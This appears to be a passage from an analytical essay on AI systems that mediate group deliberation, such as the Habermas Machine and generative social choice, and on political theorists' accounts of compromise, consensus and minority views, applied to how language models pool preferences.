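The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed the same nine questions in groups. On the questions where views changed most, people came to agree more by shifting towards one side rather than to the middle. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

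### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues measured each text's position by comparing its embedding with those of two sentences, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing. This placed every opinion and group statement on a line between the two. They then calculated which mixture of the majority's and the minority's positions best matched each group statement.

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its weight in the first statement was also 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement would be at +0.42 and the revised one at +0.28, so the revision moves towards the centre but stays on the majority's side. According to the researchers, this happens because the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority.

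By this measure, 96% of the group statements were compromises, since they fell within the range of their members' opinions. But the measure doesn't distinguish an intermediate proposal from a statement that sets out both positions or takes none. It is also fairly noisy, as the positions it gave to members' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the views they reported on a rating scale.

### One statement about speed limits

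An example from Bakker and colleagues' system shows what a compromise can leave out. Three people gave opinions on whether to lower speed limits. The first was happy with the higher limits but wanted to reduce and better enforce some of the lower ones, such as the 30 mph limit in built-up areas. The second wanted lower limits to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third was mostly content and approved of the reduced limits near schools and parks.

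The system's statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then calls for stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and more education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement answers the question, and a driver or a road-safety campaigner could object to it. But it is not very specific, because it gives no figures and doesn't explain how enforcement should change. It also drops the main proposal. Two of the three people wanted a lower limit somewhere, but the statement endorses the current ones. It turns the second person's environmental reasons for lower limits into topics for an education campaign that nobody had asked for. The researchers picked this example at random from their statements on divisive questions with three opinions, so they didn't choose it to flatter the system, but it is only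 one case.

### Does support cost specificity?

Vague statements are likely to do well because they make fewer claims that people could reject. Suppose 90% of people accept any given claim, independently of the others, and people endorse a statement only if they accept every claim in it. A one-claim statement then gets 90% support, and a five-claim statement gets 59%. The chance that all five members of a group endorse the statement is 59% with one claim and 7% with five. But extra detail can also win people over. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage might accept one that exempts small firms.

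Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, scored support and quality separately for statements written by people rather than a model. They asked 44 US university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 interviewed Americans would support each draft, and the students could revise their drafts to raise the predicted total. One group of students could listen to the interviewees explain their reasons, while the other saw only how support was distributed.

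A second model graded the quality of the drafts on how specific they were, how well they justified their proposals, and whether they acknowledged other perspectives. Specificity scores ran from 0, for no clear stance, to 3, for several details that depend on one another. The speed-limit statement would probably get a 1, the score for a general direction.

Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Drafts by the students who heard the reasons averaged 0.46 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.35 for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. So drafts of different quality can get similar predicted support. But most of the difference in quality came from acknowledging other perspectives, and specificity was almost the same in both groups, at 1.68 and 1.57.

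The interviews give better evidence that vague statements win more support. One student without access to the reasons described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to win broader support. A student who did have access concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Both had found that they could raise the score by committing to less, whether by padding the text or cutting it.

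That doesn't directly measure a trade-off. The main analysis compares the two groups of students, whereas a direct test would take one policy, vary only how specific it is, and ask real people whether they support it. The predicted support may also misrepresent how people react to detail. GPT-4.1 matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but when one student added a subsidy for small businesses, the score did not change. If the score doesn't reflect details, students have little reason to include them.

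Specificity depended more on the topic than on access to the reasons. In both groups, drafts on the minimum wage scored between 62 and 68 out of 100, and drafts on hiring scored between 42 and 44. Ravi and colleagues suggest that students knew more about the minimum wage, or had tired by the second task. The first task also asked what the minimum wage should be, which invites a number.

The Habermas Machine has some protection against vagueness because its writing model was trained on statements that people had rated highly for quality, whether or not they agreed with them. Its statements scored higher than human mediators' statements on both agreement and quality, but all of this work was done in small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that expanding the procedure to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce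 "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

They suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, making it easier to notice what had disappeared. But each level selects for agreement again, so a detail would have to survive three rounds of selection instead of one.

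### The objection to aiming for agreement

Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself, however informative the statements are. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces, how inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality it implies. According to Zaghouani's summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never proposed organizing deliberation around reaching consensus. People need some agreement before they can reason together, but that doesn't make agreement the purpose of the discussion.

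Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design narrows what counts as political, simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. This criticism fits the procedure, in which members write opinions and critiques and rank texts but never answer one another, and the machine does all the drafting. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to enthusiasm for technological fixes in democratic politics.

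In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a more testable version of the objection, that members may have agreed only on wording while their underlying conflict remained the same. He points out that the 2024 study did not measure whether members came to respect or understand their opponents. The change in members' own views is some evidence that more than the wording changed, but members reported no change in 60% of rounds. A person can also endorse a statement without thinking any better of those who disagree.

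The developers, Tessler and colleagues, replied to much of this in their 2026 paper. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't personally believe it. A group statement could therefore record what the members agree and disagree on, and set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They regard the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticize and reject, and say that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". They accept that separating the members may prevent trust and empathy from developing, but argue that people may also be more candid when nobody is judging them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, members often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure.

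The reply about recording disagreement is good in principle, but the 2026 paper itself describes the statements in the 2024 study as declarations of shared values, of the form "We believe". The election favours a statement that names a disagreement only if members rank such statements highly.

Zaghouani would require every candidate statement to include a line naming the value conflicts that remain unresolved. In the speed-limit example, the line might be "Members disagree about lowering the limits in built-up areas." The system would also choose among candidates by a weighted score that rewards endorsement, coverage of the group's main views and inclusion of minority views, and subtracts points for leaving out important critiques. Nobody has yet tested the proposed system, and the weights would be open to dispute. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants agree on a range for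 them beforehand.

### Several statements instead of one

In 2023, Fish and colleagues proposed an alternative called generative social choice, in which a model writes a short list of statements instead of a single text. Each statement represents an equal share of the group. With a list of ten, if any tenth of the people would all welcome the same statement, the method aims to ensure that at least one of them gets a statement they like at least as much.

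In the imagined survey on income inequality, a list of ten would have five or six statements in favour of a higher minimum wage, two for job training, one or two for universal basic income and one for lower taxes on the wealthy. A shorter list could leave out the last group's view, as could happen under Cai and Zheng's guarantee. The minimum-wage statements needn't repeat one another, because they could give different reasons or propose different amounts.

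Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this protects minorities without requiring any one statement to be common ground. Each statement can be as specific and one-sided as the people it represents, so there is no pressure to remove what others dislike. But a group that has to sign one document or adopt one policy still has to choose among the statements.

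### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues also look for a single statement, but ask what conditions it must meet to count as common ground. They object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. The minority's weight of 0.29 or 0.36 in the Habermas Machine's statements is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee the minority any influence in a particular group.

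Their alternative is a version of the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of people the power to block a share of the possible statements that matches the group's size. The possible statements are whatever a language model might write, each counted by how often the model would write it. A group T, out of n people, blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set S of other statements, and that set's share of the model's output, μ(S), is large enough:

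$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

When ε is zero, a group of 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70% of the output. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which no group can block a statement measures how far the statement is from being common ground.

The rule can choose a compromise where the Schulze method would not. Suppose 51% of people rank three statements in the order A, C, B, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. The Schulze method picks A. If the model writes each statement equally often, the 49% prefer two thirds of its output to A, which is more than the 51% they need to block A. The 51% block B in the same way. Neither group can block C, the compromise, because each prefers only a third of the output to it.

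But the result depends on how often the model writes each statement, as well as on what people prefer. If the model wrote A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the 49% could no longer block A, and the 51% could block C. The majority's favourite would then be the only statement left. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the people involved must find the mix of possible statements broadly acceptable.

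Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, whereas the veto lets the minority block it. But suppose the hundredth statement is instead a concrete proposal that 80% of people like best and 20% like least. The 20% prefer 99% of the model's output to the proposal, and they need to prefer only 80% plus ε to block it, so they can do so for any ε below 0.19. If everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, nobody can block those. A veto that protects minorities from insults can therefore also lead to a noncommittal statement being chosen over a popular plan.

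The theory also bears on whether the Habermas Machine's 16 candidates are enough. Chooi and colleagues prove that statements nobody can block at a given ε make up at least a share ε of the model's output. At ε = 0.1, a batch of 16 therefore has at least an 81% chance of including one. To identify one, their method draws many statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes that person's least favourite until one is left. By their formula, it needs about 10,800 statements to have a 95% chance of success at ε = 0.1, however many people are in the population. A reward model could make most of those choices for people, but the guarantee would then depend on the reward model's accuracy.

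They tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for a range of invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from common ground by their measure. Statements that a language model wrote specifically as common ground generally did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population. But the measure uses only people's rankings, so a carefully negotiated compromise or a platitude could score well.

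## What political theorists say is lost in compromise

Political theorists distinguish a hard-won compromise from a platitude by asking what each party gave up. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, May (2005) defines a compromise as accepting a position you still think is worse than your own because other people disagree with you. If they change your mind, you have corrected your view without conceding anything.

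Suppose one party wants to raise the minimum wage and another wants lower taxes on the wealthy. The first party corrects its position if new evidence about jobs persuades it to drop its proposal. It compromises if it accepts a smaller rise alongside a tax cut only because it lacks the votes for anything better. The people who saw different tosses of one coin would likewise be correcting their opinions if they shared their results, whereas the members with opposed bell curves would be conceding something if they met in the middle.

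### Bargains, compromises and consensus

A bargain needs less than a compromise in this sense. *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) uses the example of Abraham buying a burial site from Ephron in the Book of Genesis. Margalit supposes the site is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, so any price in between leaves both better off. They settle on 400, which gives Ephron 200 of the 250 shekels to be gained.

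Margalit calls any deal within that range an "anemic" compromise. A "sanguine" compromise requires both sides to make real concessions and end up not too far from the middle, which here is 325. A clear case also breaks a deadlock without either side coercing the other, and the concessions show that each side recognizes the other's point of view. The stronger side may even take less than it could have won, to avoid seeming to dominate.

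Gutmann and Thompson (2012), in *Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson urge compromise in U.S. politics*, an excerpt from their book *The Spirit of Compromise*, call an agreement a consensual compromise when the parties already share the relevant values and nobody has to give way. In a "classic" compromise, every side sacrifices something to improve on the status quo. Gutmann and Thompson also set aside deals in which nobody gives anything up, as when two sisters want the same orange, but one wants only the juice and the other only the peel.

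The philosopher John Rawls described a further possibility, an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same basic principles of justice for different reasons. In Legal Theory Lexicon's (2004) example, Catholics might accept them because of natural law, and secular humanists for reasons of their own. May points out that this isn't a compromise either. Rawls presents the shared principles as the best ones for a society with many moral outlooks, so people who accept them aren't settling for second best.

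### Principle and integrity

Margalit thinks we should judge people more by their compromises than by their ideals, because "compromises tell us who we are". He traces our mixed feelings about compromise to two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, one good can always substitute for another, so a compromise is always possible and a bad one is just a mistake. In the religious picture, some things must not be traded, and giving them up is a betrayal.

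Margalit rules out what he calls rotten compromises, agreements that set up or maintain a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. The victims are usually not party to them. His main test case is the United States Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808. James Madison defended this clause by arguing that the previous arrangement had allowed imports with no end date. Margalit replies that no agreement should sacrifice a whole generation for the benefit of later ones, and that twenty years of imports came close to doing so.

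In the lectures, Margalit holds that a rotten compromise is justified only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. His later book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, also treats compromise as a great political virtue with moral limits. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* reads the book more strictly, as saying that a single clause permitting humiliation ruins an agreement and that no necessity excuses it. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) uses a separate category, "dirty" compromises, which politicians ought to make even though they do something wrong by making them.

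May's objection covers ordinary compromises too. If you accept a policy you think is morally worse, something is lost, and you need a reason to accept that. Practical reasons are often enough. A politician may lack the votes for anything better, or may fear violence if the conflict continues. But many theorists think there are also principled reasons. May quotes Richard Bellamy and Martin Hollis, who wrote that liberals have "principled as well as pragmatic reasons for embracing compromise" because it fits with mutual respect and concern for the collective good. Bellamy developed the idea in *Liberalism and Pluralism* (1999).

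To test this, May imagines a politician, Jane, who supports abortion rights and public funding for abortion, and whose party has a secure majority. May rejects several reasons for her to concede something to reasonable opponents. The question is difficult and Jane might be wrong, but May replies that the compromise might be wrong too, and that doubt alone doesn't make a halfway policy safer. Jane can show her opponents respect by answering their arguments seriously and not insulting them, and she can include them in the debate without including their views in the law. May also argues that fair terms of cooperation need not be terms that everyone finds morally acceptable. The same reasoning, May says, would apply to a politician who opposed abortion, if that position were correct.

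Andersen (2019), in *What does morality require when we disagree?*, replies that we have a principled moral reason to accept democratic decisions we disagree with. If so, disagreement can change what is right all things considered, and there could also be a principled reason to compromise. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement never matters in itself. It is less clear that the argument applies to Jane, because a duty to accept defeat in a vote doesn't obviously imply a duty to make concessions after winning one.

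Kirshner (2018) questions the argument from respect for a different reason. Representatives make political compromises on behalf of citizens, so we can't assume these deals have the value of a compromise between two people who know each other.

### Settlements that follow nobody's reasons

A compromise can also leave a policy without a consistent rationale. Gutmann and Thompson describe the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and removed about $30 billion a year in deductions. Democrats wanted to close loopholes for the wealthy, but their belief in progressive taxation gave them no reason to cut the top rate so far. Republicans wanted lower rates but had to accept that the wealthy would pay a larger share of income tax. The Act makes sense as a deal, but neither side's principles would have produced it.

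Majority voting can make the problem worse. Suppose a council with a balanced budget votes separately on whether to cut taxes, keep spending at its current level, and avoid a deficit. The answers can't all be yes, because cutting taxes without cutting spending would create a deficit.

| | Cut taxes? | Keep spending? | Balance the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes |
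| Third member | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable plan, but the majority's answers add up to an impossible one.

Some concessions give the other side almost nothing. May examines a proposal, which Gutmann and Thompson's earlier work seems to suggest, to fund abortions only from taxes that supporters of abortion rights had set aside for the purpose. Opponents' taxes would then have to replace that money in the budget for other services, so opponents would still pay indirectly, and the policy would be almost the same as ordinary public funding.

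Incoherence isn't always a good reason to reject a deal. The council could make its budget coherent by adopting one member's whole plan, but the other two members would each lose on two of the three questions. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the inconsistency does. A budget that is impossible to carry out has to change, but a tax law can still work well even if legislators passed it for different reasons.

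### Open conflict and real alternatives

Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, objects to making agreement the goal of politics more than to compromise itself. She argues that two models of democracy leave out the passions and group loyalties that attach people to it. In the "aggregative" model, which she traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, politics consists of combining preferences and striking deals between interests. In the "deliberative" model, which she associates with Rawls and Habermas, free and equal people are expected to reason their way to a consensus.

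Mouffe's central argument is that every consensus excludes somebody. People who all value liberty and equality still interpret them in conflicting ways, and reasoning alone can't settle which interpretation is right. To end the discussion, somebody has to choose one and reject the others. Presenting the outcome as simply rational hides this choice and makes it harder to challenge. Mouffe wants political opponents to treat one another as "adversaries", who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She regards compromises as part of politics, but only as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

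Mouffe also predicts that when parties stop offering real alternatives, people will lose interest in politics or form political identities around religion, ethnicity or morality instead, which makes conflicts harder to manage. Her evidence is mainly the growth of cynicism and of the extreme right in Europe, and both could have other causes. Her argument about exclusion doesn't depend on this prediction. But that argument doesn't show that all exclusions are equally bad, and Mouffe accepts that a democracy must put some limits on legitimate debate.

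### Eccentric and minority thought

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill was concerned for unusual individuals. He gives three reasons not to follow a custom merely because it is the custom. The people who established it may have had too little experience or misinterpreted what they had. The custom may suit them but not you. Even if it does suit you, following it without thinking gives you no practice in making judgements.

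Mill thought society benefits from eccentric people because a few of their experiments in living improve on established practice, and everyone else can then adopt those improvements. He thought most people are bad at recognizing them in advance, because "Originality is the one thing which unoriginal minds cannot feel the use of." He called the rule of public opinion "collective mediocrity" and complained that its ideal of character was to be "without any marked character", which is close to what critics now say about chatbots.

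Mill defends eccentricity in conduct that mainly affects the person concerned, so his argument doesn't apply to compromise over tax rates, which affect everyone. He also cites China as evidence, claiming that it had stood still for thousands of years because its customs made people alike. This is bad history, but the case for letting people experiment doesn't depend on it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

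In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) defends agreements that leave the deepest questions open. People in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, judges might all rule that an employer must reinstate a dismissed worker, but disagree about whether employment law should serve liberty, equality or economic efficiency.

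Sunstein considers agreements with few stated reasons an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show mutual respect. But these agreements give little guidance when the next case is different. If judges rule that an employer was wrong to dismiss a worker but never say why, other employers have to guess which dismissals the ruling covers.

Gutmann and Thompson describe the opposite pattern in Congress. Almost everyone agreed that taxes should be fairer and health care more affordable, but the agreement broke down as soon as legislators had to negotiate specific provisions. So an agreement can be shallow in two ways. It can be too vague to commit anyone to a policy, like "Everyone deserves a decent living," or it can be specific but give no reason, like "Raise the minimum wage by 5%." Leaving out fundamental reasons can make a specific agreement possible.

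### What compromise achieves

Gutmann and Thompson mainly argue that refusing to compromise has drawbacks too. Refusing favours the status quo, which includes whatever happens if politicians do nothing. In the summer of 2011, for example, Congress had to agree to raise the limit on US government debt. Rejecting the deal could soon have left the government unable to pay all its bills, so things would not have stayed as they were.

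They also argue that a compromise can be bold. In a polarized legislature, they say, combining big ideas from both sides is likely to work better than looking for small points of agreement. Suppose one party values getting its way on tax rates at 8 points and on deductions at 2, while the other party's values are the reverse. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each party 5 points. Letting each party win on the issue it cares about more gives each 8. This is still a compromise because each party gives up the other issue, but it combines two partisan policies instead of two moderate ones.

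A deal that benefits everyone who made it can still harm people who had no say. Gutmann and Thompson warn that legislators often satisfy one another by spending more, which leaves younger or future generations with the debt. Margalit notes that Britain and France compromised in the Munich agreement of 1938 at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to it.

People can also agree on the terms of a dispute without agreeing on how to resolve it. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this "meta-consensus". For example, opponents might accept each other's values as legitimate, or agree on which options are worth considering. Margalit thinks the hardest step in the dispute over Jerusalem's Temple Mount would be over if Jews and Muslims agreed to treat it as a dispute about using the site and not about sovereignty over it.

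This kind of agreement leaves the disagreement in place, but it can help the middle option win. Suppose everyone agrees that the options lie along a single line, and each person prefers closer options to more distant ones on either side of their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote.

Baume and Papadopoulos (2022) review the objections to compromise in democracies and the replies to them. They conclude that most of the objections can be qualified, if not refuted, but they don't defend compromise without reservation.

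### From settlements to pooled policies

None of these theorists was writing about language models. The experiments described so far don't test whether their objections apply to these models, so the comparisons that follow are arguments rather than findings.

The objection about integrity applies least well to language models. Annotators usually judge responses alone and never accept a worse one because somebody else disagrees, so by May's definition they don't compromise. A developer might be compromising, but the annotators have made no agreement that they could be ashamed of.

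Margalit's question about what should never be traded does apply to language models, and the answer depends on how the developer combines preferences. In a logarithmic pool, any member with positive weight can veto a response by giving it a probability of zero. In a sum of rewards, enough approval can outweigh any objection. Suppose nine people like a demeaning joke 3 units more than a harmless one, and the person it demeans likes it 20 units less. The average reward still favours the demeaning joke by 0.7. If the original model was equally likely to tell either joke, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model would tell the demeaning one 99.9% of the time. To rule out such a response, a developer needs a separate rule that no amount of approval can override.

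Some ways of combining preferences don't produce compromises. Andersen puts compromise in the same class of procedures as voting, delegating to experts and flipping a coin. A linear pool is like the coin flip, because each time one member's answer is used without being moved toward the middle, and the other members get nothing. Tuning at a small β is more like a winner-takes-all vote.

A model's answers may contradict each other if a developer tunes it on related questions separately. If the three council members' votes were the training data, tuning at β = 0.1 would turn each two-to-one majority into odds of about 1,000 to one, so the model would recommend lower taxes, the same spending and a balanced budget almost every time. At β = 1, it would reproduce the split on each question, but somebody who asked all three separately would still get this impossible combination 30% of the time. Picking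 one member at random to answer all three would avoid the problem. These figures assume that training on one question doesn't affect the answers to the others, though in a real model it probably would. Annotators who saw the whole budget in a single response could also reject the combination.

Compromise may hide more conflict in a model than in a legislature. Legislators know what they conceded and can reopen the deal, and reporters can tell the public who opposed it. Users of a tuned model see only its answer, and if β is small they could easily mistake a narrow majority for near-unanimity. Annotators don't normally get to see the result and object to it, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group could criticize a draft before the final vote.

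A tied vote among annotators also resembles the political deadlock that Gutmann and Thompson describe. The answer that the starting model was more likely to give remains the more likely one, although nobody has decided that it is better.

A balanced answer doesn't fully meet Mouffe's objection. If a model sets out "all reasonable views", somebody has chosen which views count as reasonable, and the answer may look neutral because it doesn't mention that choice. A developer could publish its criteria and the annotators' disagreements. Users can also ask for the opposing case, which is far easier than reopening a law, but everybody else still gets the default answer.

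Pooling preferences could remove reasons from responses, as well as positions. Suppose three equal groups all support job training, one because it helps the economy, one because it is fair and one because it reduces welfare spending. Each group most prefers the response that gives its own reason, then one that gives no reason, and is indifferent between the other two. The response with no reason is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others by two to one. Its Bradley–Terry score is therefore higher than theirs by the natural logarithm of 2. If a model starts with equal probability on all four responses, tuning at β = 0.1 gives the one with no reason a probability of 99.7%.

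This is much like one of Sunstein's agreements, except that the people involved never chose to leave their reasons out. It also depends on each group disliking the others' reasons, because otherwise a response that gave all three could win.

Mill's worry about minority thought has the closest counterpart in language models. In the imagined survey on income inequality, 10% of people chose lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model began by giving every answer equally often, tuning it at β = 0.1 would leave that answer in about one response in 25 million. A valuable new idea may start with even less support, and annotators who prefer familiar text would put it at a further disadvantage. Mill also observed that public opinion allows fashions to change "provided all change together". Similarly, when a company updates a widely used model, millions of people could start getting a different standard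 answer at the same time.

A legislature often has to choose one policy for everyone, such as a top tax rate, but a model can give two people different advice about planning a year off work. Mill wrote that a man can't get a coat to fit him unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Similarly, a steerable model can fit its answer to the user, and a model that offers several answers lets the user choose one that fits.

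Neither option addresses Mill's point about practice, because a person who lets a model choose their plans gets no better at choosing, however original its suggestions are. Tailored answers could also make Mouffe's problem worse, because people who always get advice that suits their own views may seldom meet their adversaries' arguments, which a range of answers would still show them.
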